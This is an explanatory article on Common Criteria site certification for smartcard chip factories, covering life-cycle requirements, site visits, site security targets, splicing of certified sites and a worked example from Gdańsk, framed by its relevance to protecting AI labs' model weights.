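# Common Criteria Site Certification and What It Offers for Securing AI Labs

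## Common Criteria and the inspection of factories before 2007

Site certification means evaluating and certifying a place where companies make secure products, such as a chip factory or a software office, separately from any one product. It is part of the Common Criteria, the international standard (ISO/IEC 15408) for evaluating the security of IT products, and was formalized in 2007. Before then, evaluators inspected factories only as part of evaluating a particular product, so the next product required another inspection.

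The practice comes from the smartcard industry. Frontier AI labs, like smartcard makers, hold something that a single theft can compromise permanently. Anyone who copies a lab's model weights, the numbers learned in training that make up an AI model, can run the model. How much assurance a method built for chip factories could provide about such a lab depends on what the inspectors check and how they reach a verdict, both of which come from ordinary product evaluation.

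### Who does what in an evaluation

The Common Criteria grew out of the American TCSEC, known as the Orange Book, and the European ITSEC and Canadian CTCPEC that followed it. The Common Criteria Project, a group of seven government bodies from six countries, reconciled the three, according to its introductory brochure. It published version 1.0 for comment in January 1996 and version 2.0 in May 1998. The purpose was to let people compare the results of independent evaluations, so that a buyer in one country could make sense of a result from a laboratory in another, as Persson (2024) explains in *Introduction to Common Criteria for developers, evaluators and certifiers*.

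The manual that evaluators follow, Common Criteria's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2007), sets out the duties of the four parties to an evaluation. The sponsor commissions the evaluation, and so normally pays for it. The developer makes the product and supplies design documents and other evidence. An evaluation laboratory tests the product and reaches the verdicts. An evaluation authority, usually called the certification body, runs the national scheme, monitors the laboratory's work and issues the certificate.

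The sponsor and the developer may be the same company, but otherwise a different organization must fill each role to prevent undue influence. The separation matters because the laboratory's customer is often the company with the most to gain from a pass. In a typical case, BSI, the German Federal Office for Information Security, certified a family of Infineon security chips on 30 September 2024. Infineon was the applicant and TÜV Informationstechnik was the laboratory, according to *Comparing certificates* in the sec-certs database.

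The object under test is called the target of evaluation, or TOE, and can be a whole product or part of one. For a smartcard chip, the TOE typically includes the circuitry, some configuration data, the guidance documents and any software the chip maker supplies with the chip. The card's operating system and applications usually come from someone else and are outside the TOE, so a certificate for the chip gives no assurance about a banking application running on it.

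In the security target, the developer sets out the threats to the product, the objectives that address them, the detailed requirements, and how the product meets each requirement. A group of manufacturers or buyers can also write a protection profile, a reusable set of requirements for a category of product, and individual security targets can then claim to conform to it. Functional requirements cover what the product does, such as checking a user's identity, while assurance requirements cover the grounds for believing that it does so properly, including the security of the place where the developer makes it.

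Every verdict starts as inconclusive and becomes a pass or a fail as the work proceeds. The overall verdict is a pass only if all the individual verdicts are passes, so a good product from a badly run site can still fail.

Part 5 of the Common Criteria (2022) groups the standard's assurance requirements into seven evaluation assurance levels (EALs), as follows. The last column uses the standard's scale of attack potential, which scores the time, skill and equipment an attack needs.

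| Level | Name | Development security component | Attack potential the product must withstand |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAL1 | Functionally tested | none | Basic |
| EAL2 | Structurally tested | none | Basic |
| EAL3 | Methodically tested and checked | ALC_DVS.1 | Basic |
| EAL4 | Methodically designed, tested and reviewed | ALC_DVS.1 | Enhanced-Basic |
| EAL5 | Semi-formally designed and tested | ALC_DVS.1 | Moderate |
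| EAL6 | Semi-formally verified design and tested | ALC_DVS.2 | High |
| EAL7 | Formally verified design and tested | ALC_DVS.2 | High |

A higher EAL requires more evidence and costs more. EAL4 is probably the highest level that a company can afford to retrofit to an existing product line. EAL6 requires a formal model of selected security policies and a much more thorough account of the design. A sponsor who wants more than one level provides, but does not want to pay for the next, can add single components or replace existing ones with stronger ones. The standard calls this augmentation, and a plus sign after the level marks it. The standard does not recognise an EAL with a component missing.

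The current protection profile for security chips, BSI-CC-PP-0084-V2-2026, has been valid since 25 February 2026. Sec-certs lists it under *Security IC Platform Protection Profile including Functional Packages* and gives its level as EAL4 plus ALC_DVS.2, ALC_FLR.2 and AVA_VAN.5. AVA_VAN.5 is the highest vulnerability-analysis requirement, under which the product must resist attackers with high attack potential. Chip makers have in effect combined the attack resistance (AVA_VAN.5) and factory security (ALC_DVS.2) of EAL6 with the lighter design evidence of EAL4. The number alone can mislead, since a chip at "EAL4+" under this profile has to withstand stronger attackers than a plain EAL5 product does.

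### A smartcard chip from design to delivery

Chip makers accept such strict rules for their factories because a card's chip must resist attack even when the attacker has the card. The card holds PINs, stored balances, personal data or cryptographic keys, and once issued it can be anywhere in the world, with nobody in control of it. Anything an attacker learned or altered at the factory weakens the chip's defences.

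The *Security IC Platform Protection Profile with Augmentation Packages* (2014), written by four chip makers and certified by BSI, divides the life of a card into seven phases. In phase 1, a software developer writes the program that will run on the card. The chip maker typically installs all or most of it during manufacturing, so the code has to travel from one company to the other. Anyone who steals it on the way can take their time searching it for errors.

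Phase 2 covers the design of the chip and the chip maker's own software for it. This phase produces a set of files, which a thief can copy without anything going missing. Stolen design files would show an attacker the location of the shields and sensors that protect the chip against tampering. A saboteur with write access could do worse by adding a hidden function that every later stage would reproduce.

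Phase 3 covers manufacturing and starts with the photomasks, the plates that carry the pattern of each circuit layer. Mask making is a specialised trade, and one mask shop may serve many chip makers. Someone who steals a mask, or the data used to make it, learns part of the chip's layout, and can also learn the card's software if it is stored in read-only memory that the masks define. An altered mask puts the same change into every chip on every wafer made with it.

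The wafer factory then uses the masks to build the circuits on discs of silicon, each holding many chips. A thief there could steal unfinished or surplus chips and damage dozens while learning how to open one. A saboteur could weaken a protective layer that ordinary function tests don't check.

The chips are tested next, with equipment that needs access no cardholder should have. A chip may carry dedicated test software. BSI's profile treats that software as a mere tool, but evaluators must still verify that nobody can abuse it after delivery. Test access left open by mistake or on purpose would be a back door. Rejected chips are also worth stealing, because the defect that made a chip fail can leave its secrets readable. At around this point the manufacturer also writes the first data into each chip, and the security functions may depend on some of it.

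In phase 4 a packaging plant cuts the wafers into chips and encloses them. The chips are so small and numerous that a few could go missing unnoticed unless somebody counts them, and a dishonest employee could swap genuine chips for others. In phase 5 the finished card is assembled. In phase 6, personalisation, the card receives one user's data. This is perhaps the best phase to steal from, because a thief can use a copied key or PIN without attacking the chip. Phase 7 is everyday use of the card.

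The inspection of the chip maker's sites does not cover all of this. The profile's requirements for the production environment apply until TOE Delivery, and the chip maker chooses when that happens. If it delivers wafers or loose chips, delivery comes after phase 3 and the requirements do not cover the packaging plant. If it delivers packaged chips, delivery comes after phase 4 and the requirements cover the plant too. They do not cover the personalisation centre in either case, so anyone who relies on the card needs some other reason to trust that centre.

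### The life-cycle requirements

The Common Criteria gather the requirements on how and where a developer works into a class called ALC, for life-cycle support. In 2007 it had seven families:

- ALC_DVS, development security: the protection of the places where people design and make the product.
- ALC_CMC, configuration management capabilities: how the developer labels versions and controls who may change them.
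- ALC_CMS, configuration management scope: which items those controls cover, from the product alone up to the development tools.
- ALC_DEL, delivery: how the finished product reaches the customer without tampering.
- ALC_LCD, life-cycle definition: the model the developer follows to organise development and maintenance.
- ALC_TAT, tools and techniques: the programming languages, compilers and, for hardware, the design and simulation tools.
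- ALC_FLR, flaw remediation: how the developer tracks reported security flaws, corrects them and informs users.

None of the seven assurance levels includes ALC_FLR, so a sponsor has to add it, as the 2026 chip profile does. The 2022 edition of the Common Criteria methodology has two more families, one for development artifacts (ALC_TDA) and one for products composed of separately evaluated parts (ALC_COMP).

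Whether a shipment falls under development security (DVS) or delivery (DEL) depends on who receives it. DVS covers unfinished wafers going from the factory to the packaging plant, and DEL covers finished chips going to the customer. The evaluator should make sure that delivery is no weaker than the other protections, so if a chip must resist strong attackers, its packaging and transport should too. To check, the evaluator can visit the distribution site, buy the product through the regular channel and examine the seals, or ask customers how their goods arrived.

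### What ALC_DVS demands

The lower component, ALC_DVS.1, is called "Identification of security measures". It requires the developer to document all the physical, procedural, personnel and other measures needed to protect the confidentiality and integrity of the product's design and implementation during development, which guards against theft and sabotage respectively. The requirement covers factories because the Common Criteria methodology states that "Development includes the production of the TOE." Without that sentence, the requirement could be read as covering only engineers and their offices.

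The description has to cover each location, the work done there, the measures in force and the transport between locations. Physical measures include access control during and outside working hours. Procedural measures include granting access, revoking it when someone leaves the team, escorting visitors, and moving protected material between sites. Personnel measures are the checks on new staff, and the "other" category includes measures such as the logical protection of development machines.

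The requirements for configuration management are fixed, but those for development security depend on which measures are "necessary" for the product. The evaluator looks first in the security target, which might require staff to have a security clearance. If the target gives no guidance, the evaluator decides what is necessary. An evaluator who finds the developer's measures too weak should justify the finding by identifying a potential vulnerability that an attacker could exploit.

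ALC_DVS.2, "Sufficiency of security measures", keeps all of this and also requires the documentation to justify that the measures give the necessary level of protection. Under ALC_DVS.1 the developer lists its measures and the evaluator has to find what is wrong with them, whereas under ALC_DVS.2 the developer has to explain why they are enough. A developer with good measures can therefore fail because its explanation is poor.

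The justification has to match the attack potential that the product claims to withstand, so a chip at AVA_VAN.5 needs factories that can hold off capable attackers. It should show how the measures support one another and cover every site and every role up to delivery. The methodology gives examples of what might convince an evaluator. A developer could keep the design files on an isolated system with only the software needed to maintain them, install nothing on it later, and screen all incoming data for hidden functions. The methodology also calls for testing these defences, for instance by independently trying to get into the machine, install a program on it or extract information by logical attacks. That comes close to a penetration test of the site, although it appears as part of an example and the evaluator can accept other arguments.

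Under both components, the evaluator then examines the developer's confidentiality and integrity policies. These should state which information is secret, which material nobody may alter without permission, and which staff may read or change each. The evaluator next checks whether staff follow the policies.

### The site visit

Documents alone are rarely enough to answer that question, so the evaluator also visits the site. There the evaluator can watch the measures in operation, examine the records they produce, and interview staff to learn whether they know the rules and their own responsibilities.

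The visit is strongly preferred but not obligatory, because the methodology describes it with "should" rather than "shall". After consulting the certification body, an evaluator may skip the visit and gain confidence in other ways that give equivalent assurance. The evaluator must still establish that the developer is applying the measures.

The evaluators first review the developer's documents for the whole ALC class and make a checklist of the questions the documents leave open. They discuss the checklist and a draft report with the certification body before they visit the site. The first visit should come early, while the developer can still correct serious faults, and evaluators may have to return to the same site to see other phases of development. After the visit, they record the results and complete the report.

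Evaluators cannot see everything a site does in a day or two, so they check samples. For example, they might check a selection of visitor records to see whether the escort rule was followed each time. The sample should be representative and unbiased, and the developer should not know exactly what is in it beforehand. Evaluators may accept an isolated error if there is a good explanation, but if the error is systematic, the developer must fix the problem and the evaluators must draw a completely new sample. However, the visit is scheduled in advance, so staff can follow the rules more carefully than usual while the evaluators are there.

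The methodology includes part of an example checklist for EAL4, which shows how concrete the questions are. The developer states that a security fence protects the premises. The evaluators ask whether the fence is strong and high enough to prevent easy intrusion, and they record that they consider it adequate. For the building, the developer lists a main entrance beside a reception desk and a goods entrance with two roller shutters. The evaluators ask whether the list is complete. On site, they find an unlisted emergency exit and note that it can't be opened from outside and that the shutters can be operated only from inside.

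The second entry shows why site visits are useful, because reading documents would not have revealed the missing door. The first is less reassuring because the checklist gives no height for the fence and no length of time it should hold back an intruder. The verdict therefore rests on the evaluators' judgement, and another laboratory might have judged differently. The same fence and door appear in the specimen checklist of the 2022 Common Criteria methodology, and the rest of its text on development security has changed very little.

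Sites had personnel and IT measures to inspect as well as physical ones. *How to Write Site Security Targets* (Krummeck, Sonnenberg and colleagues, 2006) lists cameras, guards, badges, secure areas and fire alarms among the physical measures. The personnel measures include rules for hiring and departure, staff training and incident reporting, and the logical measures include hardening IT systems and providing secure connections for people working from home. The paper counts confusion as a threat as well as malice, since a developer might work in the wrong branch of the code or skip a review step.

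### The same sites again for every product

The burden was tolerable for a small developer. According to Common Criteria's *Site Certification* (2007), in which BSI and several laboratories proposed a remedy, a company with one building for design and testing, and perhaps a second for mass production, can have everything evaluated once and reuse the result for its next product with little trouble.

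Many developers, however, made products that might pass through a dozen or more sites around the world. Each product used a different set of sites, and the set could change, for example when testing moved from Cologne to Berlin. Krummeck and colleagues mapped the network of sites behind a single product and found that the developer had even outsourced the servers for configuration management, which made another company's server room part of the place where the product was made.

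Mask shops faced the most repeated inspections. One shop might figure in the evaluations of many chip makers, carried out by different laboratories under different national schemes, though its fence and staff were the same each time. Suppose, for illustration, that ten chip makers each brought two products a year for evaluation. If every evaluation included a visit, the shop would be inspected twenty times a year. Likewise, a developer with five products that each passed through eight sites would need forty site inspections, even if it had only twelve sites in all.

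Evaluators could save trips within an evaluation by combining the visits for configuration management, delivery and development security. Two obstacles prevented them from saving trips across separate evaluations.

One obstacle to reusing factory inspections was that each verdict on development security applied to a particular product. Evaluators judged which security measures were necessary for that product, given its security target and claimed resistance to attack, so a pass for one chip did not automatically carry over to another from the same factory. The other obstacle was that the 2007 Common Criteria methodology sets out no explicit requirements for evaluators to produce evidence that others could reuse, and leaves the matter to the national schemes. Laboratory reports could also contain commercially sensitive details of the site, which a developer would not want its competitors'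 evaluators to see. A product's certificate could be recognized abroad while the findings about the factory stayed with one laboratory.

*Site Certification* illustrates the result with a product evaluated in Australia but developed at sites around the world. If one Australian laboratory had to inspect every site itself, its staff would have to make an "extensive world tour", which would take "an enormous amount of time and money", and repeat it for the developer's next product. The paper gives no figure for the cost. The demand for change came from developers, who wanted to stop paying for evaluation work that somebody had already done.

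## 2007: a certificate for the site alone

In October 2007 Common Criteria published a procedure, CCDB-2007-11-001, to meet that demand. BSI, which led the work, and the laboratories had already tested it in trial evaluations, but they published no trial results alongside it. A chip maker, or a subcontractor such as a mask shop, could now have a site evaluated once, and evaluators of later products could rely on the certificate while it was valid.

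BSI and the laboratories left the life-cycle requirements unchanged and explained how to apply them without a product to examine. Most of the new material covers the document that defines a site and the rules for combining certified sites into a product's production chain.

### What counts as a site

A developer can define a site as its whole development environment or almost any part of it, such as one building, a single floor, or parts of several locations. A site can contain one department or several companies.

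Two boundaries define what the certificate covers. The physical boundary is one or more locations, each identified by its address and type. The logical boundary is the role the site plays in a product's life cycle, such as making photomasks or testing wafers. Suppose a chip maker designs circuits on the second floor of a building and tests wafers in the basement. If the logical boundary includes only the testing, the certificate gives no assurance about the design work, even though the same guards protect both.

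How a developer divides its operations into sites is partly a commercial decision. One large site needs only one certificate, but a change anywhere in the site can put the whole certificate in question. A developer with many small sites can replace one certificate and leave the others alone, but there are more certificates, and more handovers between sites to check. In conference slides from when the procedure was still in draft, Krummeck and colleagues advised developers to justify the combination of activities they put into one site. They also wanted boundaries precise enough for another evaluator to fit the site into a product evaluation later.

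### The site security target

The developer describes the site in a site security target (SST), modelled on the security target of a product. A building has no security functions of the kind a chip has, so an SST contains only assurance requirements, and all of them must come from the life-cycle class, ALC. It has seven parts:

- The introduction identifies the site and describes its physical and logical scope, including the organisations there, the items they handle and the life-cycle phases they serve.
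- The conformance claims give the version of the Common Criteria, the ALC requirements that the site claims to meet, and the level of attack potential for which it is suitable.
- The security problem definition lists threats and organisational security policies, which are rules the site must follow. Each threat needs an attacker, an asset and a harmful action, for example a cleaner who steals source code.
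- The security objectives are the goals that answer those threats and policies, with an argument that they are enough.
- The extended components definition contains any requirement the developer had to invent because the standard has none that fits. It is often empty.
- The security requirements are the ALC components themselves, with an argument that they meet the objectives.
- The site summary specification describes how the site meets each requirement and identifies the documents that prove it.

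Common Criteria treats the summary specification as the most important part of the Site Security Target (SST) because evaluators elsewhere will use it. The developer describes what the site needs from the rest of the production chain and what it supplies in return. Internal details can mostly be left out, since the SST may become public. For development security, for instance, the developer explains how items are protected on their way to and from the site and what it expects the other end to do, but it usually needs to write nothing about programming tools.

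Deciding how much detail to include in the SST is difficult. If it is too brief, a later evaluation that relies on it will fail, because the evaluators cannot tell what the site does. Yet the evaluation criteria allow the developer to omit the details for a given requirement, so a site can pass its own evaluation with an SST that is of little use to anyone else.

Evaluators check the SST against a new class of criteria, AST, which has one family for each of the SST's seven parts. Most of the checks are for consistency. Every objective must trace back to at least one threat or policy, and every threat must have objectives that address it. The justification can be a single line stating that a certain objective directly counters a certain threat.

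That is a low bar, and the format's designers knew it. Krummeck and colleagues described the threats, policies and objectives as boilerplate, with each objective derived one for one from a threat. They conceded that the formal content "may be questionable", because the requirements come from earlier evaluations, but defended it on the grounds that it takes little effort to write and evaluate and makes the SST complete enough to stand alone. That seems fair, provided nobody mistakes a pass on the SST for a judgement on the site, which comes from the ALC work.

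### Judging a procedure when there is no product

The ALC requirements refer to the product almost everywhere, so a site without a product could not meet them as written. BSI and the laboratories pointed out that the standard already allows evaluation to run alongside development, and that a competent developer has its procedures in place before starting work. Site evaluators therefore examine those procedures.

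Where the standard requires a label on the product, evaluators check that the site has a process for labeling products properly. Where it requires a list of the items that make up the product, they check the site's instructions for drawing up such a list. For programming tools, they can check that the site tells staff to use only the language features defined in the tool's documentation. They can also interview the programmers, or look at code from earlier products, to see whether staff followed that rule.

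Development security needs less adjustment, since fences and guards exist whether or not a product does. The evidence that staff follow the rules can come from earlier products or from the site visit. The justification that ALC_DVS.2 requires does change. For a single chip, the developer would argue that one set of measures is sufficient, but for a site it has to justify each combination of measures that it might use for future products, unless the site plainly makes only one type of product in one way.

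Delivery is an exception. A site should claim ALC_DEL only if it sends finished products to users, and will fail the requirement otherwise. Bundesdruckerei's Berlin plant, which makes electronic passports and identity cards, claims it, according to the plant's certificate (BSI, 2024).

Reading the requirements this way postpones some of the work. A site may have excellent instructions for configuration lists and still produce an incomplete list for a particular chip, so evaluators check the actual list during the product evaluation. Evaluators normally check the tools requirement, ALC_TAT, while examining the product's source code or circuit description. Without a product they cannot check it in full, and they may find a fault only later.

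If the certificate is valid and its claims match the product, the product's evaluators accept the site's development security, including its locks, alarms and staff checks, without examining it again. This saves repeated work, but it also means that a mistake by the laboratory that evaluated the site carries over to every product that uses the site.

### The minimum requirements

Every site, whatever it does, must reach ALC_CMC.3 for configuration management and ALC_DVS.1 for development security. ALC_CMC.3 requires the site to identify the items it handles and control changes to them. The site must also meet some level of ALC_CMS, which governs what goes on the configuration list, but Common Criteria is inconsistent about the minimum. The section on basic requirements sets it at ALC_CMS.3, the section on the contents of an SST sets it at ALC_CMS.1, and the glossary leaves ALC_CMS out of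 the minimum requirements.

In practice, the AST criteria in the procedure's seventh chapter determine which components an SST must claim, because evaluators apply them to reach a verdict. Criterion AST_REQ.1.7C requires ALC_DVS.1, ALC_CMC.3 and ALC_CMS.1, or higher components in the same families. An SST therefore needs no CMS component higher than ALC_CMS.1 to pass.

The difference is considerable for a site like a design office. ALC_CMS.1 requires the configuration list to include the product and the evaluation evidence. ALC_CMS.3 also requires it to include the product's parts and its implementation, meaning the source code or circuit description. The weaker rule shouldn't let an insecure product through, since a product at EAL3 needs ALC_CMS.3 and one at EAL4 needs ALC_CMS.4, and its evaluators would have to check whatever the site certification had not covered. But the developer, having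 paid for a reusable certificate, cannot reuse part of it.

Everything else is optional, including delivery, tools, flaw remediation and any higher level of the compulsory families. Sites claim what their customers' products will need. Bundesdruckerei's plant has the EAL5 levels ALC_CMC.4, ALC_CMS.5 and ALC_TAT.2, plus ALC_DVS.2 from EAL6.

### From certificate to product

The procedure has three parts, which different people may carry out years apart.

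To certify a site, the developer defines its scope, writes the SST and assembles the documents. A laboratory then evaluates the SST against the AST criteria and the site against the ALC requirements it claims, using the same methods as in a product evaluation. If the evaluation succeeds, the certification body issues a certificate and a report. If it fails, the developer can rewrite the SST, change the scope, or give up. A company with one badly protected building can therefore leave it out of the scope and obtain a certificate for the rest. This is legitimate because the building's problems will come up again in the evaluation of any product that passes through it.

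Splicing joins several sites into one larger site, called a composed site. The evaluator checks whether certificates cover every requirement and are still valid. Anything not covered needs its own evaluation before the sites can be joined. The developer can then use the composed site directly in a product evaluation or apply for a certificate for it.

Integration happens during the product evaluation. In the product's security target, the developer claims the ALC requirements for the product's assurance level. If a single certified site covers the whole life cycle, the evaluator only has to confirm that its certificate is valid. Otherwise splicing comes first, and the evaluator also has to evaluate the life-cycle definition if no certificate covers it completely. Once all the requirements are accounted for, the evaluator records in the product's evaluation report that the ALC work is complete.

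In the example of the product evaluated in Australia, schemes near the sites would certify them, and the Australian scheme would only have to do the splicing.

### Why splicing is the weak point

BSI and the laboratories called splicing "the most crucial point" of the process. The ALC requirements give assurance about each site, but they do not guarantee that a combination of good sites is equally good.

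Suppose a mask shop expects its customers to send layout data encrypted with a key the shop issues, while a design centre normally hands over its data on a disk to whatever courier its customer names. Each arrangement may be acceptable by itself, and each site may have a certificate, but if the two sites work together without changing these arrangements, the disk travels unencrypted.

The main safeguard against such gaps is ALC_LCD, the requirement on life-cycle definition. The developer has to provide a model of the product's life cycle, from planning to delivery, and describe how each site meets the requirements needed for the product. When evaluators apply ALC_LCD to a single site, they look at the phases inside it. For splicing, they look at the interfaces between the sites and have to establish that the developer has chosen the right sites, and that the phases do not contradict one another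 and work together. In the case of the unencrypted disk, the evaluator should notice that the design centre does not supply what the mask shop expects.

Each site's SST states the attack potential for which the site is suitable. As the other safeguard, the evaluator checks that none of these levels is lower than the one the product claims to withstand under AVA_VAN. The reasoning is that a thief who cannot break the chip will go to the least protected factory that holds its secrets.

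The comparison is simple, but it depends on what each site has claimed. The procedure's guidance on writing an SST makes the attack-potential level part of the conformance claims. The AST criteria for those claims cover only the version of the standard, the ALC components and any extensions to them. An evaluator who followed only the criteria could therefore pass an SST that states no attack potential, leaving the product's evaluator with nothing to compare. If a site at ALC_DVS.1 claims to resist strong attackers, the claim is little more than an assertion, because the owner has not had to justify the site's security measures.

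ALC_LCD is the looser of the two safeguards. At its usual level, ALC_LCD.1, it requires a life-cycle model that gives the necessary control over development and maintenance, which has more to do with good management than with preventing hostile interception. The guidance for applying it to splicing is one short paragraph. Much therefore depends on how well each SST describes what enters and leaves the site. Krummeck and colleagues warned that other evaluators might not have access to the underlying evidence, and said that the SST should be sufficient without it. Since then, European schemes have added confidential audit reports that laboratories can pass to one another.

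### A chip made at five sites

A hypothetical case shows what the rules require when site certificates do not fully match what an evaluation needs. A company wants to certify a chip at EAL4 augmented with AVA_VAN.5, so the chip must resist attackers with high attack potential. According to the table of components in a site certification report by ANSSI (2019), the French national cybersecurity agency, EAL4 includes ALC_CMC.4, ALC_CMS.4, ALC_DEL.1, ALC_DVS.1, ALC_LCD.1 and ALC_TAT.1. Five sites take part, all of which have at some time held a certificate with the right levels of ALC_CMC, ALC_CMS and ALC_DVS.

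| Site | Work | State of its certificate | What evaluators must redo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software office | Writes the chip's own software | Valid, but without ALC_TAT.1 | The tools requirement only |
| Design centre | Designs the circuits | Valid and sufficient | Nothing |
| Mask shop | Makes the photomasks | Expired | Every requirement the site claims |
| Wafer factory | Makes the wafers | Valid and sufficient | Nothing |
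| Packaging plant | Tests and packages the chips, ships them to customers | Valid, but for moderate attack potential | Development security and delivery |

The software office has the easiest problem. Its earlier customers may have made products at EAL3, which has no tools requirement. Evaluators now have to examine the office's compilers and programming languages against ALC_TAT.1, but all the earlier results, including those on physical security, still stand. The office can ask for an updated certificate that includes ALC_TAT.1, or the evaluators can assess the tools as part of the chip's own evaluation and leave the certificate as it is. The second option saves the cost of recertification, but the next customer at EAL4 will have the same gap.

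Once the mask shop's certificate has expired, Common Criteria allows only a re-evaluation, even if the shop has not changed since its last inspection. While a certificate is in force, a site that makes minor changes can keep it up to date through a lighter process called assurance maintenance, and only bigger changes call for recertification. In a re-evaluation, the evaluators have to go through all the requirements the shop claims, although they can probably reuse many of the old documents if these are still accurate. They could again do this inside the chip's evaluation without issuing a new certificate, but that would be a poor choice for a mask shop with many customers, because it would bring back the repeated inspections that the procedure was meant to end.

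The packaging plant could be the most expensive to fix. Its certificate is valid and contains every component that EAL4 requires. It still fails because the plant claims to resist only moderate attack potential. The procedure has no separate instructions for this case, but its logic implies a remedy. Only development security and delivery depend on attack potential, so the configuration management results can stand. The plant has to raise the claim in its SST, and the evaluators have to assess its protection and shipping arrangements against stronger attackers. If the plant is already better than its old claim, the work is mostly paperwork. If it isn't, the plant may need stronger walls, faster guard response or safer transport before anyone can certify it at the higher level.

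The chip company could instead use another plant. It could also lower the chip's claim to AVA_VAN.4 to match the plant, but buyers who expect the chip to conform to the industry's protection profile would not accept that.

After the three repairs, the splicing remains. The company describes the chip's life cycle, and the evaluator checks each handover: code from the software office to the factory, layout data from the design centre to the mask shop, masks to the factory, and wafers to the packaging plant. Before 2007, all five sites would have needed a full evaluation. In this example, one needs a full evaluation, two need a partial one, and two need none. If all three deficient sites get new certificates, the company's next chip from the same five sites will need only the splicing, until one of the certificates expires.

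### One floor in Gdańsk

*Site Security Target Lite* (2018) is the public version of an SST from Sii, a software contractor that develops and tests smartcard software in Gdańsk, Poland, for the chip maker NXP Semiconductors. Sii has written that it needed certification because of this work. The cover gives the year 2018, but the version is dated 14 February 2019.

The physical scope is the tenth floor of the Olivia Prime office building, with seven project rooms and a server room. The logical scope is writing embedded software and checking it against NXP's design and specifications, which corresponds to phase 1 of the smartcard life cycle. Sii provides the physical security. NXP provides most of the IT security, including the laptops, routers, encrypted connection and configuration management system, so the scope is limited to work for NXP, and another customer could not rely on the certificate.

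Sii sorts the assets into development data (such as source code and specifications), development tools, and physical objects. The physical objects include emulators, printed documents, and "un-fused" chip samples, presumably ones whose test access the maker has not yet permanently disabled.

Sii addresses six threats. A burglar with ordinary tools might study the site from outside and come in dressed as a cleaner. An experienced thief might bring specialised equipment. A hacker might break in over the network. Employees or subcontractors might reach material they have no authority to see, an outsider might bribe or blackmail an employee, and somebody might intercept a shipment. Sii sets thirteen objectives to cover these threats and seven policies on matters such as labelling and data transfer. Its measures for meeting them include mantraps, window sensors, a lift that takes a badge holder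 only to the right floor, and camera recordings kept for ninety days.

Sii claims ALC_CMC.5, ALC_CMS.5, ALC_DVS.2, ALC_LCD.1 and ALC_TAT.3, and assumes attackers with high attack potential. These are the ALC components of EAL6 except delivery, which does not apply because the site ships nothing to end users. On 14 June 2019, after an evaluation by the French laboratory Serma Safety & Security, ANSSI certified that the site met the five components and was suitable for products up to EAL6. The site itself cannot have an EAL, because an SST may not claim conformance to a package of requirements, although Sii's news page describes the certification as "at EAL 6 level".

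Some of the text supports the remark about boilerplate. The hacker Sii describes has "substantial expertise" and "standard equipment" and may be working for pay, which matches the example hacker in the 2007 procedure almost word for word. Standard equipment is the lowest equipment class on the attack-potential scale, so this attacker could reach a high score only through skill, knowledge or time, and Sii doesn't say how much time the attacker has. The description of visitor access gives the floor as the fourteenth instead of the tenth, probably a remnant from an SST for another building. ANSSI nevertheless validated this public version as part of the evaluation. The slip is harmless, but finding such inconsistencies is a large part of evaluators' work under the AST criteria.

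Sii's most important claim is that guards or employees react to an alarm quickly enough to prevent a successful attack. This is hard to assess from outside because Sii gives neither the reaction time nor the time a burglar would need. For the justification that ALC_DVS.2 requires, Sii relies mainly on having aligned its measures with the Minimum Site Security Requirements, a European document that lists what a site should have in place. A longer, confidential version of the SST maps the requirements to Sii's internal documents, but readers of the public version have to trust that the laboratory saw enough evidence.

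The assumptions are the most useful part for anyone who wants to reuse the certificate. Sii assumes that NXP defines the development process, provides and monitors the laptops and network devices, and supplies correct specifications. Sii's defence against the remote hacker therefore depends heavily on equipment it does not control. The evaluators of an NXP chip with software from Gdańsk have to confirm that NXP meets these assumptions, either from another site's certificate or in the chip's own evaluation. As a condition of use, ANSSI required anyone relying on the site to check that the assumptions hold. However, the AST criteria for the security problem definition cover threats and policies and have no entry for assumptions.

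The certificate is tied to the address. ANSSI (2017) had certified Sii's premises in a different building, Olivia Point, less than two years earlier. ANSSI (2021) and ANSSI (2023) each recertified the Olivia Prime floor for the same five components, the latter with an audit valid until 11 October 2025.

### Guidance without an obligation to recognise

The 2007 procedure does not oblige anyone to accept a site certificate. National schemes recognise one another's product certificates under the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement (CCRA), whose development board (CCDB) publishes two types of supporting document. According to CCDB's *Supporting Documents* (2017), mandatory technical documents contain the elements needed for mutual recognition, while guidance documents contain background material and other information that schemes need not follow. Common Criteria issued *Site Certification*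 as guidance, and its foreword describes such documents as covering areas where no mutual recognition is required.

National schemes could still adopt it, and the German and French ones did. They had to settle what it left open, such as how long a site certificate stays valid. BSI's certificate for Bundesdruckerei ran from July 2024 to September 2026. ANSSI's *Certification critères communs de la sécurité offerte par les sites* (2025) still uses the ALC and AST classes as the basis for certifying sites, and adds its own rules. If a site no longer complies, its owner has thirty days to correct the fault, after which ANSSI may suspend or withdraw the certificate. The sponsor may keep the certificate and report confidential, in which case a customer can e-mail the sponsor, copying ANSSI, to ask whether the certificate is valid. ANSSI then confirms or corrects the sponsor's answer.

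Even a stronger status under the CCRA might not have helped chip makers much. ANSSI notes that recognition under the 2014 version of the arrangement extends only to EAL2, and neither EAL1 nor EAL2 contains any development security requirement. Acceptance abroad of the sites that develop and make a high-assurance chip depended on narrower agreements or on the other scheme's willingness. The Australian scheme in the example could accept the foreign site certificates and do only the splicing, but it could also send its own evaluators to every site.

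## What a secure site must have, 2007 to 2025

The 2007 procedure let every later product evaluation reuse one laboratory's verdict on a site, but under ALC_DVS, the development security requirement, each evaluator still decided which measures were necessary. European certification bodies, laboratories and chip makers therefore wrote a common list, the Minimum Site Security Requirements (MSSR), for sites whose products must resist attackers with high attack potential.

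### From a trial to a European rule

The list became mandatory in evaluations of smartcards and similar devices on 1 July 2013, when a two-year trial began. It was written by ISCI-WG1, a working group of the International Security Certification Initiative, in which card makers and laboratories take part. In *Experience with the JIL document*, Peter van Swieten wrote that the list was needed because the Common Criteria applies the word "sufficient" to site security measures without defining it. He had just begun to use the list in one product evaluation and several site certifications, and none had finished, so his views on its effects were forecasts. He expected it to make the demands and costs of different laboratories more alike and their results easier to reuse. His main worry was that its length, about 60 pages, would raise costs wherever a developer had to add measures or an evaluator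 had more to check.

The list later split into two versions. One is part of the Joint Interpretation Library, a series in which certification bodies from France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and the United Kingdom publish shared interpretations of the Common Criteria. The other is part of the EUCC, the European Union's certification scheme.

| Date | Version | What is known of it |
|---|---|---|
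| July 2013 | Trial use begins | Mandatory for smartcards and similar devices |
| February 2020 | Joint Interpretation Library 3.0 | Basis of the EU's first version |
| October 2022 | EU 1.0 | Submitted to the group of national authorities that oversees EU certification |
| October 2023 | EU 1.1 | Adds a document history |
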